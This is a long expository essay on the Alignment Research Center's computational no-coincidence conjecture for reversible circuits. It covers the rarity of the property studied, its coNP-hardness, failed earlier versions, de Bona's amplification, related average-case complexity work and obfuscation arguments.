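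*On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, 2026) describes Gowers's conjecture as still wide open. A proof would imply that P ≠ NP. In 2004 Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff offered hope of a shortcut by conjecturing that approximate 4-wise independence guarantees pseudorandomness when a permutation is built from simple local steps. *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro, 2025) refuted this with counterexamples that work for any fixed k in place of 4.

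### How rare property P is

ARC's estimate of how rare P is treats a random circuit as if it were a truly random permutation. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being a hit, and these events are nearly independent, so the chance of no hits at all is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

The events are not exactly independent, because a permutation never gives the same output twice. Correcting for this only changes the exponent from −2ⁿ to about −(2ⁿ + 1). For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs to consider and we expect 1,024 hits. The chance of no hits is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

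ARC wanted a property so unlikely that we should not expect any circuit to have it by chance. A small chance for each circuit would not make P an outrageous coincidence, because there are so many circuits. Hilton gives the example of a 10-bit description with a 1% chance of being true. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such descriptions, so about ten should be true by chance, without any further reason.

We can check this by counting the circuits in ARC's example distribution. For each layer, there are (3n)!/(6ⁿ n!) ways to group the wires and 40,320ⁿ ways to choose the gates. Raising the product of these two numbers to the power n² gives the number of circuits. Multiplying that by the chance of P gives the number of circuits that should have P by luck.

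| n | Number of circuits | Chance of P for a random permutation | Expected number with P by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^6,414 | 10^(−445) | 10^5,969 |
| 15 | 10^22,809 | 10^(−14,231) | 10^8,577 |
| 16 | 10^27,907 | 10^(−28,462) | 10^(−555) |

From n = 16 on, we should not expect even one lucky circuit. For n = 17 the expected number is already below 10^(−23,000), and it keeps falling because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows any polynomial. (If we counted the order of the three wires entering each gate separately, the change would come at n = 17. But reordering the wires only turns one of the 40,320 gates into another, so this would count the same circuits several times.)

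The first condition covers reversible circuits of every size, and some much larger circuits should have P by chance. This does not threaten the conjecture, because V can check circuits that large directly. A circuit needs close to 2ⁿ gates, up to a logarithmic factor, to have P by chance, and V may take time polynomial in the circuit's size, which is enough to try all 2²ⁿ inputs and look for hits. V can also do this for n up to 15, since there are at most 2³⁰ inputs.

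Some circuits do have P, for obvious reasons. For example, the circuit that negates every bit turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones, so there are no hits. A single NOT gate on the last wire is also enough if nothing else changes that wire. Circuits like these make P more common than the estimate for random permutations. For n = 16, ARC's distribution produces the negating circuit with probability at least 10^(−27,907), which is already far more than the estimate of 10^(−28,462). ARC attributes this excess to structure, and the conjecture is that a short advice string can always describe that structure.

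The estimate e^(−2ⁿ) itself rests on treating circuits as random permutations. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, cite the theorem of Gay and colleagues as the reason we know that P is rare. The theorem does imply this, but with a much weaker bound. Let X be the number of hits. If the outputs are pairwise independent (k = 2) up to a tiny error, X has a mean of about 2ⁿ and a variance of at most about 2ⁿ. Having no hits means being a full 2ⁿ below the mean, and by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of this is at most

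2ⁿ / (2ⁿ)² = 2⁻ⁿ.

For n = 10 this is about one in a thousand. The bound tends to 0 as n grows, which is enough for the 99% condition. Pairwise independence cannot give a much better bound, because random affine permutations are exactly pairwise independent and satisfy P with probability about 2^(−n−1). That is roughly how often n random linear equations in 2n unknowns contradict one another. Larger values of k give stronger bounds for deeper circuits.

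Hilton calls the rarity of P a very weak consequence of the conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom. This is right only if "pseudorandom" covers algorithms that run for about 2ⁿ steps. Even with a random permutation, an algorithm has to try around 2ⁿ inputs before it can expect a hit, so a polynomial-time algorithm could hardly detect that a circuit has none. The proved theorem about k-wise independence is more useful here than the usual form of the open conjecture.

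### A circuit that V may have to accept wrongly

The second condition allows V to make some mistakes, and an example from the Alignment Research Center shows why it probably has to. Take a circuit that leaves the first n wires alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. The first n bits now have no influence on whether an input is a hit. Only the n bits in the middle still matter, since the last n are 0, and they can take 2ⁿ values. Each value has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving a hit. We therefore expect one hit, where an ordinary circuit has 2ⁿ, and the chance of none is

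(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

V has to accept the 37% of these circuits that have P. To tell them apart from the other 63%, it would need evidence that none of the 2ⁿ middle values gives a hit, and such evidence has no obvious short form. The only visible structure, the n untouched wires, is the same in both groups. ARC concludes that pointing out these wires ought to be enough to make V accept, in which case V also wrongly accepts the other 63%.

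This adds very little to V's error rate on random circuits, because only a tiny share of them have n untouched wires. The example also shows that an advice string can provide evidence for P that falls far short of a proof. "The first n wires do nothing" raises the probability of P from e^(−2ⁿ) to about 37%. In ARC's earlier terminology, this is a heuristic argument, and V would check such arguments much as a proof verifier checks proofs.

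### Two versions that failed

ARC's first version of the conjecture used ordinary Boolean circuits with n input bits and one output bit. The surprising property was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. A random function would do this with probability 2^(−2ⁿ), so the property seems almost as unlikely as P.

One problem was that random Boolean circuits do not behave like random functions. With many layers of gates, most of them compute a constant. Suppose that every gate is a random function of two random wires from the layer before, and compare the values on the wires for two different inputs. If the values differ on a share d of the wires in one layer, then at least one of the two wires feeding a gate in the next layer differs with probability 1 − (1 − d)², and when that happens the gate's output differs half the time. The new share is d − d²/2 on average. Starting from 1/2, it falls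 to 0.375, then 0.305, then 0.258. Once two inputs give the same values on every wire of a layer, they give the same values in all later layers, and in a deep enough circuit this happens to all the inputs.

If about half of random circuits always output 1, the conjecture is false. V has to accept all of them under the first condition, so it cannot reject 99% of random circuits under the second.

A cleverer distribution whose circuits do resemble random functions would make the conjecture true for a trivial reason. V can run the circuit on seven fixed inputs and accept if the output is 1 every time. A circuit that always outputs 1 passes this test, while a random function passes with probability 1/2⁷ = 1/128, which is below 1%. This verifier ignores the advice string, so we could not infer from its success whether explanations exist.

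The second attempt prevented V from succeeding by this kind of sampling. It used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property that the circuit never outputs n zeros. As with P, we would expect about 2ⁿ inputs to give n zeros. But these are only one in 2ⁿ of all inputs, so V would almost never find one by testing a polynomial number of inputs, and nearly every circuit would pass the test.

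Constant circuits remained a problem. A circuit that has collapsed to a constant gives the same output on every input, and that output is rarely n zeros, so nearly all such circuits have the supposedly rare property.

Reversible circuits solve this problem because different inputs always produce different outputs. Canetti and colleagues find it plausible that a random reversible circuit becomes steadily more random as one adds gates, and note that natural distributions of ordinary Boolean circuits do not appear to behave this way. ARC fixed n of the input bits and read n of the output bits, which let it keep the property from its second attempt almost unchanged.

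ARC is not committed to this version either. It cares about the informal principle, so it would want to revise the conjecture if someone found a clever sampling method that made the conjecture trivially true.

### Triangle counting, where the principle is true

Before turning to circuits, ARC tested the no-coincidence principle on graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Hilton reports that the principle is true in this simpler setting.

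A random graph has three groups of n vertices each, and every pair of vertices from different groups is joined with probability p = 1/√n. (Any constant multiple of this p would also work.) A triangle consists of one vertex from each group, with all three joined. There are n³ possible triangles, so the expected number of triangles is n³p³ = n^1.5. The variance is also of order n^1.5, so the standard deviation is of order n^0.75.

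ARC counts it as an outrageous coincidence if a graph has at least about n^(1.75+ε) triangles, where ε is any fixed positive number. This is around n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the mean. If the number of triangles followed a normal distribution, a count this high would be so unlikely that we should not expect it in any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs. ARC later applied the same standard to P.

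The proposition is that for every ε there is a verifier that runs in linear time and meets two conditions:

- Every large enough graph with this many triangles has an advice string that makes the verifier accept, and the string's length is at most proportional to the number of edges.
- For a random graph, the chance that any such advice string exists tends to 0.

The limit on running time is essential here. With polynomial time, the verifier could simply count the triangles.

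The proof goes as follows:

1. Write the edges between groups 1 and 2 as an n × n matrix A₁, with a 1 for each pair of joined vertices and a 0 for every other pair. Let A₂ and A₃ describe the edges from group 2 to group 3 and from group 3 back to group 1. The number of triangles is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of A₁A₂A₃, because each diagonal entry counts the routes that leave a vertex of group 1, pass through the other groups and return to it.
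2. Subtract p from every entry to get matrices M₁, M₂ and M₃. The number of triangles is now the trace of M₁M₂M₃ plus a quantity that depends only on how many neighbors each vertex has in each other group. The verifier can compute this quantity in linear time. In a random graph it is close to n^1.5. If it is far too large, or if there are far too many edges, the verifier accepts without needing advice. Otherwise the surplus triangles must come from the trace of M₁M₂M₃.
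3. Let s be the largest singular value of M₁, which is the most by which M₁ can stretch a vector. Let ‖M‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Multiplying by M₁ stretches each column of M₂ at most s times, so ‖M₁M₂‖ ≤ s‖M₂‖. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives trace(M₁M₂M₃) ≤ s‖M₂‖‖M₃‖.
4. With an ordinary number of edges, ‖M₂‖‖M₃‖ is of order n²p = n^1.5. A graph with n^(1.75+ε) triangles must therefore have an s of at least about n^(0.25+ε). In a random graph, s is only about 2n^0.25, by standard results on random matrices.
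5. The advice consists of two vectors u and v of length 1 for which uᵀM₁v = s. To check them, the verifier adds up uᵢvⱼ over the edges and subtracts p times the product of the sum of u and the sum of v. It accepts if the result is above n^(0.25+ε/2). In a large random graph no advice can succeed, because s is the largest value that any two vectors of length 1 can reach.

The last step solves the cherry-picking problem for graphs, because the fact that s is small for a random graph rules out every advice string at once.

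For example, when n = 10,000, p = 1/100, and a typical random graph has about 3 million edges and 1 million triangles. We can instead divide the vertices into 100 communities, each with 100 vertices from every group, and join two vertices from different groups exactly when they belong to the same community. This graph also has 3 million edges, and each vertex has 100 neighbors in each of the other two groups, as we would expect in a random graph. But it has 100 × 100³ = 100 million triangles.

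Its largest singular value, after subtracting p, is 100, compared with about 20 for a random graph. For the advice, u and v can each be 1/√200 on the vertices of one community, −1/√200 on those of another, and 0 elsewhere. This advice identifies two of the communities responsible for the surplus triangles.

Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result from triangles to polygons with any fixed number k of sides. The vertices now form k groups arranged in a cycle, with edges only between neighboring groups. The number of polygons is the trace of A₁A₂…A_k, so one can again use an inequality between the trace and the singular values. They also extended the result to permanents, which is more surprising because computing a permanent exactly is #P-hard.

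Hilton considers the reason for these results relatively uninteresting. In the triangle case, every large surplus has the same kind of explanation, a singular value that is too large, apart from irregularities that the verifier can find by counting neighbors. ARC concluded that polygons and permanents weren't rich enough to give an interesting principle, and moved on to circuits, which can carry out any computation and so could have P for many more kinds of reasons.

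## How far the conjecture falls short of NP = coNP

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a circuit has property P, and finding one would prove that the classes P and NP are equal. Even a verifier that decides this with the help of advice, without ever making a mistake, would prove NP = coNP. ARC's conjecture is weaker because it allows mistakes on 1% of random circuits.

### Deciding P is coNP-hard

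A problem is coNP-hard if we can translate every problem in coNP into it in polynomial time. The usual starting point is unsatisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean circuit D with n input bits and one output bit outputs 0 on every input. Given an instance of any problem in coNP, we can write the algorithm that checks certificates for a "no" answer as a circuit whose input is the certificate. The answer is "yes" exactly when no certificate works, that is, when the circuit is unsatisfiable.

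The Alignment Research Center translates D into a reversible function C on 3n bits. Call the three blocks of n bits x, y and z, and write z̄ for z with every bit flipped. Then

C(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if D(x) = 1,

C(x, y, z) = (x, y, z̄) if D(x) = 0.

This is reversible because x passes through unchanged, so we can work out D(x) from the output and tell whether to flip z back. To look for hits, set z to n zeros. If D(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros, and the input is a hit. If D(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. So C has property P exactly when D is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" here, which is a slip.)

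For n = 1, suppose D outputs its input. Then C maps 000 to 001 and 010 to 011, but it leaves 100 and 110 unchanged, so those two are hits. If D instead computes x AND NOT x, which is always 0, all four outputs end in 1, so C has P.

To finish the proof, we need to build such a function from reversible gates, and evaluating D takes wires on which to store intermediate values. A similar problem came up for Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, which concerns whether two reversible circuits agree on every input. There, no wire has a known starting value, and Jordan's solution evaluates a formula by permuting five bits. Property P allows an easier method because it only concerns inputs that end in zeros, so the last wires can serve as blank storage. If D has s gates, we can use 3(s + 1) wires as follows:

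1. Feed D's inputs in on the first wires. For each gate g of D in turn, apply the reversible gate that sends (a, b, c) to (a, b, c XOR g(a, b)), where c is an unused wire among the last s + 1. Since c starts at 0, it now holds the output of g.
2. Flip the very last wire if D's output is 0.
3. Apply the gates of step 1 again in reverse order, which resets the s storage wires to 0.

The output now ends in s zeros followed by one more bit, which is 0 exactly when D(x) = 1. This circuit therefore also has P exactly when D is unsatisfiable. A circuit D with 99 gates becomes a reversible circuit with 300 wires and 199 gates.

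Deciding P is in coNP, because a hit is a short certificate that a circuit lacks P. It is also coNP-hard, so it is coNP-complete.

### What changes at 100%

Suppose some V accepts every circuit with P, given the right advice, and rejects 100% of the circuits without P, whatever the advice. Then the advice string is a certificate that a circuit has P, so deciding P is in NP. Every other problem in coNP can be translated into P, so those problems are in NP too.

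This is enough to make the two classes equal, as Jordan notes. If a problem is in NP, then the same problem with its "yes" and "no" answers swapped is in coNP, and hence in NP, so the original problem is in coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then P has short certificates, and the algorithm that checks them is a V that makes no errors.

The argument works only if the distribution of random circuits includes the hard cases. ARC's example distribution produces only circuits with n² layers on 3n wires. The construction above fits because it has 2s + 1 gates and (s + 1)² layers are available. We can put each gate in its own layer and fill the remaining places with gates that do nothing, which are among the 40,320 allowed.

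A V that never errs would amount to a proof system with unusually short proofs. In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed that NP = coNP exactly when there is a proof system for propositional logic in which every tautology (a formula that is true for all values of its variables) has a proof of polynomial length.

The conjecture is weaker than NP = coNP. The circuits that V accepts for some advice must form a set in NP that contains every circuit with P but at most 1% of random circuits. If NP = coNP, the set of circuits with P meets these conditions, since P is rare enough. But a much larger set could also meet them, so the conjecture could be true even if NP ≠ coNP. ARC's researchers expect that the conjecture is true and that NP ≠ coNP.

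### NP versus coNP in December 2026

Whether NP = coNP is still an open question. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a 3 December post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. A proof that NP ≠ coNP would have settled that problem, because if P equalled NP, NP would also equal coNP, since a problem in P stays in P when "yes" and "no" are swapped. A proof that NP = coNP would not settle P versus NP, so Fortnow's post does not rule one out, but *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a Go Check Yourself web page dated 5 December, still lists Cook and Reckhow's approach to NP versus coNP as open.

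Two results from late 2026 come near the question. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. This hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether a formula made of three-variable clauses is satisfiable, and said that every algorithm for it needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithm takes about

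2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, which is less than 2^(cn) for any c once n is large, but still far more than any polynomial. A record of its run on an unsatisfiable formula is a certificate of unsatisfiability, though much too long a one for NP.

The new algorithm does not help with P either. Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the traveling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating P also adds too many. The standard translation has a variable for each wire at each layer, about 3n³ for ARC's circuits, while trying every relevant input takes only 2²ⁿ runs of the circuit.

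In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result means that computing the permanent of a matrix takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. But the algebraic circuits it covers can only add and multiply, and Fortnow warns in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that they may be much weaker than Boolean circuits. For example, random testing quickly shows whether such a circuit computes anything other than zero. The Boolean version of this question, whether a circuit ever outputs 1, is NP-complete even with only two layers of gates.

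### Why 99% is easier than 100%

Hilton uses random strings to explain the difference between the two percentages. In a long random string of n bits, we can be confident that the share of 0s is between 49.9% and 50.1%, and that no run of √n bits strictly alternates between 0 and 1. For n = 10 million, the share of 0s falls outside this range in fewer than one in a billion strings. But neither statement is true of all strings, since one string is all 0s and another alternates throughout.

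V can use regularities like these. It can accept any circuit that looks non-random in a way that might make P hold, as long as few random circuits look non-random in that way.

For n = 10, ARC's distribution gives circuits of 1,000 gates. Such a circuit can negate every bit by using 10 gates that each flip three bits and 990 that do nothing. A random circuit has only about a 2.5% chance of containing even one gate that does nothing, so V could accept every circuit with at least 20 such gates, without any advice and without checking what the circuit computes. This rule would also accept a circuit whose gates all do nothing, in which every relevant input is a hit. At 99%, such mistakes are harmless because these circuits are so rare, but at 100%, V would have to distinguish the circuit that does nothing from the one that negates every bit.

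For n = 10, V may wrongly accept about 10^6,412 of the roughly 10^6,414 circuits in the distribution.

ARC's choice of 99% was largely arbitrary. Its researchers wanted a bold claim that avoided the question of how the allowed error should depend on n, the length of the advice, or V's running time. They suspect that V could reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. They also suspect that a suitable V exists for any fixed error ε, though its running time might grow exponentially in 1/ε. As ε shrinks, V can treat fewer circuits as suspicious and has to examine them more thoroughly.

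An exponentially small error would still allow V to accept the circuits that it probably has to accept wrongly, such as those that leave the first n wires unchanged and scramble the rest. A random gate leaves a given one of its wires unchanged with probability 576/40,320, or 1 in 70. Allowing for gates that contain two or three of the first n wires, the chance that no gate in the circuit ever changes any of them is below 34^(−n³), which is far smaller than an error of 2^(−n).

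One reader of ARC's post asked for a more direct way to measure how structured a circuit is, which might allow a simpler conjecture. The 99% condition is only an indirect substitute for such a measure.

### De Bona's amplification

If a V with 1% error exists, it may be possible to turn it into one with a smaller error. De Bona showed how to do this under an extra assumption in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (March 2025).

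Call a circuit a false accept if it lacks P but V accepts it for some advice. False accepts make up at most 1% of the circuits without P. The amplification works as follows:

1. Whether a circuit is a false accept is a question in NP. The certificate consists of an advice string that makes V accept and a hit that proves the circuit lacks P.
2. Whether a circuit lacks P is an NP-complete question, so we can translate any question in NP into it. In particular, there is a polynomial-time translation f that turns every false accept into a circuit without P and every other circuit into a circuit with P.
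3. The new verifier reads two advice strings. It runs V on C with one and on f(C) with the other, and accepts only if V accepts both times.

If C has P, it is not a false accept, so f(C) also has P, and V accepts both circuits given the right advice. If C is a false accept, f(C) lacks P, and the new verifier accepts C only if V also wrongly accepts f(C).

The new verifier has its own, smaller set of false accepts, and we can repeat the procedure with a new translation. De Bona's assumption, which the post names Reduction-Regularity, is that there is some fixed δ > 0 for which one can always choose the translation so that at least a share δ of the false accepts fail the extra test. After m rounds the error is at most

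0.01 × (1 − δ)^m,

which is below any chosen ε for large enough m.

Each round makes the verifier slower, because the new verifier has to run the previous one on f(C), which may be much larger than C. If f(C) has size |C|^γ, every round multiplies the exponent of the running time by γ. For example, suppose δ = 1/2, γ = 2 and the original V takes |C|³ steps. Seven rounds reduce the error from 1% to below 0.01%, but they increase the running time to |C|^384. The running time is still polynomial for a fixed ε, but de Bona's bounds on it and on the advice length grow exponentially in 1/ε.

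These figures assume that γ stays the same in every round, an assumption de Bona concedes may be too strong. The standard way to build f is to write out the verifier's computation as a circuit, so a slower verifier leads to a larger f(C). The exponents would then grow roughly as 3, 9, 81, 6,561.

It is also unclear whether Reduction-Regularity is true. A false accept has some structure that makes V err, and f(C) might have the same structure. De Bona finds the assumption quite reasonable, because one can translate into some other problem first and then into circuits, which would probably remove that structure. But translations also introduce structure. In ARC's translation from D, for instance, the first 2n bits always pass through unchanged, which almost never happens in a random circuit, so the 99% condition doesn't limit V's errors on such circuits. If NP ≠ coNP, V must wrongly accept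 some of the circuits that this translation produces, since otherwise its advice strings would be certificates of unsatisfiability. Reduction-Regularity only requires that V gets a fixed share of the translated circuits right, but nobody has given an argument that it does.

Hilton replied that he saw no reason to expect the assumption to be true. He found the amplified conjecture plausible, as long as the computational resources required may grow exponentially in 1/ε, and said that an unconditional proof of the amplification would not make him much less confident in ARC's conjecture.

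De Bona also considered a stronger assumption, that the original V, not just the latest verifier, rejects at least a fraction δ of the translated circuits. Each round then adds only one more run of V. If all the translations also run within the same polynomial bound, the total running time grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which grows only as log(1/ε).

Another ARC researcher objected that this would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, and thought such an equivalence was unlikely to have an easy proof. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so we could choose ε smaller than the probability of any single circuit, and the verifier would then have no false accepts. The number of rounds needed is polynomial in n (about 21,300 for n = 10 and δ = 1/2), so the result would be a polynomial-time V that never errs. De Bona agreed that a single bound for all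 the translations was optimistic.

### Related ideas in average-case complexity

The Alignment Research Center says its weakening of NP = coNP is new, as far as its researchers know. Complexity theorists had already studied other problems that combine a worst-case requirement, which covers every instance, with an average-case requirement, which covers most random instances.

One of these is refuting random formulas. Take a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and 10n clauses. Any given assignment of values satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is

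2ⁿ × (7/8)^(10n) ≈ 0.53ⁿ.

For n = 100 this is about 10^(−28), so almost every such formula is unsatisfiable. A refutation algorithm must declare most random formulas unsatisfiable, but never do so for a satisfiable one. In 2002 Uriel Feige hypothesized that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this when the number of clauses is a large fixed multiple of n. The new 3-SAT algorithm does not contradict Feige's hypothesis, because it takes more than polynomial time.

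Satisfiable formulas correspond here to circuits with P. Both are rare, and the worst-case requirement applies to them, while the average-case requirement applies to everything else. However, satisfiable formulas are not outrageous coincidences in ARC's sense, because there are so many formulas of this size that a huge number are satisfiable by chance.

The problems also use advice differently. In ARC's conjecture, advice supports the claim that a circuit may belong to the rare group. The same kind of advice would make the problem trivial for formulas, because it could be a satisfying assignment. The harder question is whether most random formulas have short certificates of unsatisfiability. Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek showed in 2006 that they do when there are about n^1.4 clauses, while the efficient refutation algorithms of the time needed about n^1.5.

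Steven Rudich posed a similar question about pseudorandom generators in 1997. A generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string. The seed certifies that the string is an output, so Rudich asked about certificates that a string is not an output. A verifier breaks the generator if it certifies a sizeable share of random strings as non-outputs and never certifies an output. Rudich conjectured that some generators are secure against such verifiers, and he said these generators produce "demi-bits". He also defined "super-bits", for which both conditions on the verifier are average-case. A verifier breaks a super-bit generator if it certifies random strings noticeably more often than it certifies outputs from random seeds.

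| Task | Worst-case requirement | Average-case requirement | What the advice supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's conjecture | Accept every circuit with P | Reject 99% of random circuits | The circuit may have P |
| The same at 100% | Accept every circuit with P and reject every other circuit | None | The circuit has P |
| Refuting random formulas | Never refute a satisfiable formula | Refute most random formulas | No advice |
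| Breaking demi-bits | Never certify an output | Certify a sizeable share of random strings | The string is not an output |
| Breaking super-bits | None | Certify random strings more often than outputs | The string is not an output |

Feige and Rudich conjectured that the tasks they described are impossible, while ARC conjectures that its task is possible. Their hypotheses do not directly contradict ARC's, because neither concerns advice that supports membership in the rare group.

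ARC's conjecture also resembles the standard notion of a problem that is easy on average. In the errorless version, an algorithm may answer "don't know" on a small share of random instances but must never give a wrong answer. V behaves similarly if we read acceptance as "don't know", because a circuit that V rejects for every advice string must lack P.

Complexity theorists have long asked whether problems that are easy on average are also easy in the worst case. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of problems that includes NP and coNP. In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara proved that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then each can be solved in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps on every instance of size n. Nobody has improved this bound to polynomial time.

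Goldberg and colleagues prove that doing so is equivalent to solving a problem about the shortest programs that print a given string within a time limit. They also prove that "relativizing" techniques, which would remain valid if every algorithm could consult the same outside source of answers, cannot succeed alone. This barrier does not formally apply to ARC's conjecture, which concerns a single problem and a single distribution and allows advice. But going from 99% to 100% also means going from most instances to all of them, and complexity theorists have no general method for doing that.

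## Reasons to believe the conjecture and reasons to doubt it

Complexity theorists often trust an unproved statement because many people have tried and failed to refute it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead believes its conjecture because of Gowers's no-coincidence principle. One of ARC's researchers acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

### Rarity, experience and small circuits

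Not even one large circuit should have P by chance, so the large circuits that do have it must differ from random permutations in some way. But this argument doesn't settle the disputed question of whether a short text can always describe that difference in a form V can check.

ARC is confident on that point partly because mathematicians have usually found reasons for apparently outrageous coincidences. Hilton uses an example to distinguish the no-coincidence principle from ordinary induction. Suppose 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s. By induction, we would expect the same share among later digits, whereas under the principle we would expect only that the bias has a reason, which might or might not make it continue. If the bias continued for no reason, the inductive prediction would be right but the principle would be false.

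However, the mathematical record is a biased sample. One reader of ARC's post objected that mathematicians choose to study well-behaved objects such as π, so their experience is weak evidence about arbitrary computations.

ARC has also experimented with small reversible circuits. When another reader asked why a circuit drawn at random from those with P should have a short explanation, ARC replied that small circuits drawn this way had very obvious structure and that it was immediately clear why P was true. ARC has published little else about the experiments, and the reply does not include the number of wires, the number of circuits, or the method for finding circuits with such a rare property.

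A rough calculation makes the result plausible. One simple way to have P is for a single bit to survive the whole computation. It starts as a 0 on one of the last n wires, passes through every gate either unchanged or flipped, and ends as a 1 on one of the last n wires. Each of a random gate's three outputs equals a given input bit with probability 1/70 and equals its opposite with probability 1/70, so the bit survives one gate with probability 6/70. It survives all n² layers with probability

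(6/70)^(n²).

For n = 10, the chance that a random circuit has a surviving bit is more than 10^(−107), after allowing for the ten possible starting wires and for where and how the bit must end. The chance that a circuit satisfies P by luck is about 10^(−445). Circuits with a surviving bit therefore outnumber those that satisfy P by luck by more than 10^337 to one. They are also easy for V to verify, because the advice can list the wires that the bit passes along.

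But a random sample of circuits with P will mostly contain the most common kinds of structure. The conjecture also covers circuits that have P for reasons too rare to appear in such a sample.

### Aaronson's doubt

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he later wrote up for his blog, Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that a random neural network with the rare property would by default have it "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason", and the same doubt applies to circuits.

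Aaronson (2024) asked a similar question about quantum computers in a talk, *Circuit Conspiracies*. He asked whether most quantum circuits that nearly always output the same string are easy to distinguish from completely random quantum circuits. He connected this with Christiano's question about neural networks that never produce a particular output.

ARC's question is about all circuits with P, and its answer can differ from the answer for most of them. Most circuits with P might have a feature as simple as a surviving bit, while a few have P for reasons no advice could convey. The typical circuit would then be easy to recognize, but the conjecture would be false. Or most circuits with P might look completely random, but each have an advice string that nobody could find without help. The conjecture could then be true even though Aaronson was right about the typical circuit.

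This distinction also affects how much we could conclude from a refutation. Dunbar and Aaronson write that a refutation would be evidence that "inscrutable circuits can be common". But the conjecture fails if every V that meets the 99% condition misses some circuits with P, and these could be extremely rare. Inscrutable reasons would be the default in ARC's distribution only if they were more common than surviving bits. How common they are is hard to estimate, because we would have to count circuits we cannot recognize.

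### Using the seed as advice

One might try to refute the conjecture by making inscrutable circuits on purpose. Suppose an efficient procedure G takes a random seed and prints a circuit that always has P, but hides the reason so well that nobody can find it by studying the circuit. The following verifier still works for these circuits:

1. Read a circuit C and an advice string π.
2. Run G with π as its seed.
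3. Accept if G prints exactly C.

For every circuit that G can print, some seed makes this verifier accept. The verifier never accepts a circuit without P, so it rejects nearly all random circuits. The conjecture only requires the advice to exist, so the seed can be the advice even though it is impossible to recover from the circuit.

The argument can work even if some of G's circuits lack P. If the seed is at least seven bits shorter than the circuit's description, G can output at most one in 2⁷ = 128 of all circuits. That is below 1%, so the verifier still meets the 99% condition.

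This argument works against any single procedure for hiding P, but it doesn't prove the conjecture. It gives a separate verifier for each procedure, whereas the conjecture requires a single V that works for every circuit with P. V can combine the verifiers for any finite list of procedures, but there are infinitely many procedures.

We could let the advice include the procedure as well as the seed. Then V would accept everything, because for any circuit there is a program that simply prints it. There are two natural ways to restrict the advice:

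- V can demand a proof that the procedure always gives its circuits P. This V never makes a mistake, so if it accepted every circuit with P, NP would equal coNP.
- V can demand that the procedure and seed together be at least eight bits shorter than the description of C. Fewer than 1% of circuits have such a short description, so V meets the 99% condition. But nobody knows whether it would accept every circuit with P.

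Circuits with P are rare, so in principle we can describe any large one briefly by giving its number in a list of them. But recovering the circuit from this number by going through the list would take exponential time, and the second V would need a description from which it can rebuild the circuit quickly.

### What obfuscation adds

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but no longer reveals how. Canetti and colleagues propose to obfuscate reversible circuits by making many small random changes that preserve what the circuit computes. Any one change would be easy to undo, but they hope that a long sequence of changes hides or even destroys the original structure.

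Canetti and colleagues offer only informal arguments for this method, which they apply to random circuits. They do prove that a good enough obfuscator for random circuits would lead to one for all circuits, but the proof relies on a new assumption about random reversible circuits.

We can see what this means for the conjecture by obfuscating a circuit that has P for a simple reason. A circuit with only a NOT gate on the last wire is too simple, because even after obfuscation it leaves the other 3n − 1 wires unchanged. V can run it on one input and accept because the output matches the input on those wires. For n = 10, a random circuit would pass this test about one time in a billion.

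A harder case needs a function that also looks random from outside. We can build one from three parts:

1. A scrambling circuit that maps strings ending in n zeros to one another, and all other strings to one another.
2. A circuit that flips the last wire if the n − 1 wires before it are all 0.
3. A second scrambling circuit of the same kind as the first.

An input that ends in n zeros still ends in n zeros after part 1. Part 2 changes the last 0 to a 1, and part 3 cannot turn the result into a string that ends in n zeros, so the whole circuit has P. But very few inputs end in n zeros, so someone who tries random inputs would almost always see only the effect of the scrambling.

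If obfuscation could make this circuit indistinguishable from a random one, that would refute not ARC's conjecture but a stronger one that Aaronson mentions, in which V needs no advice. In ARC's version, the advice could record the two scrambling circuits and every change the obfuscator made, so V could repeat the process and compare the result with C.

Canetti and colleagues also consider circuits that come without such a record. Their new assumption is that an efficient observer learns essentially nothing from short and medium-length stretches of a long circuit drawn at random from all the circuits of the same length that compute a given function. However, nobody knows an efficient way to draw such circuits, or even to verify that a given circuit leaves every input unchanged, so they warn that their assumption may be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false.

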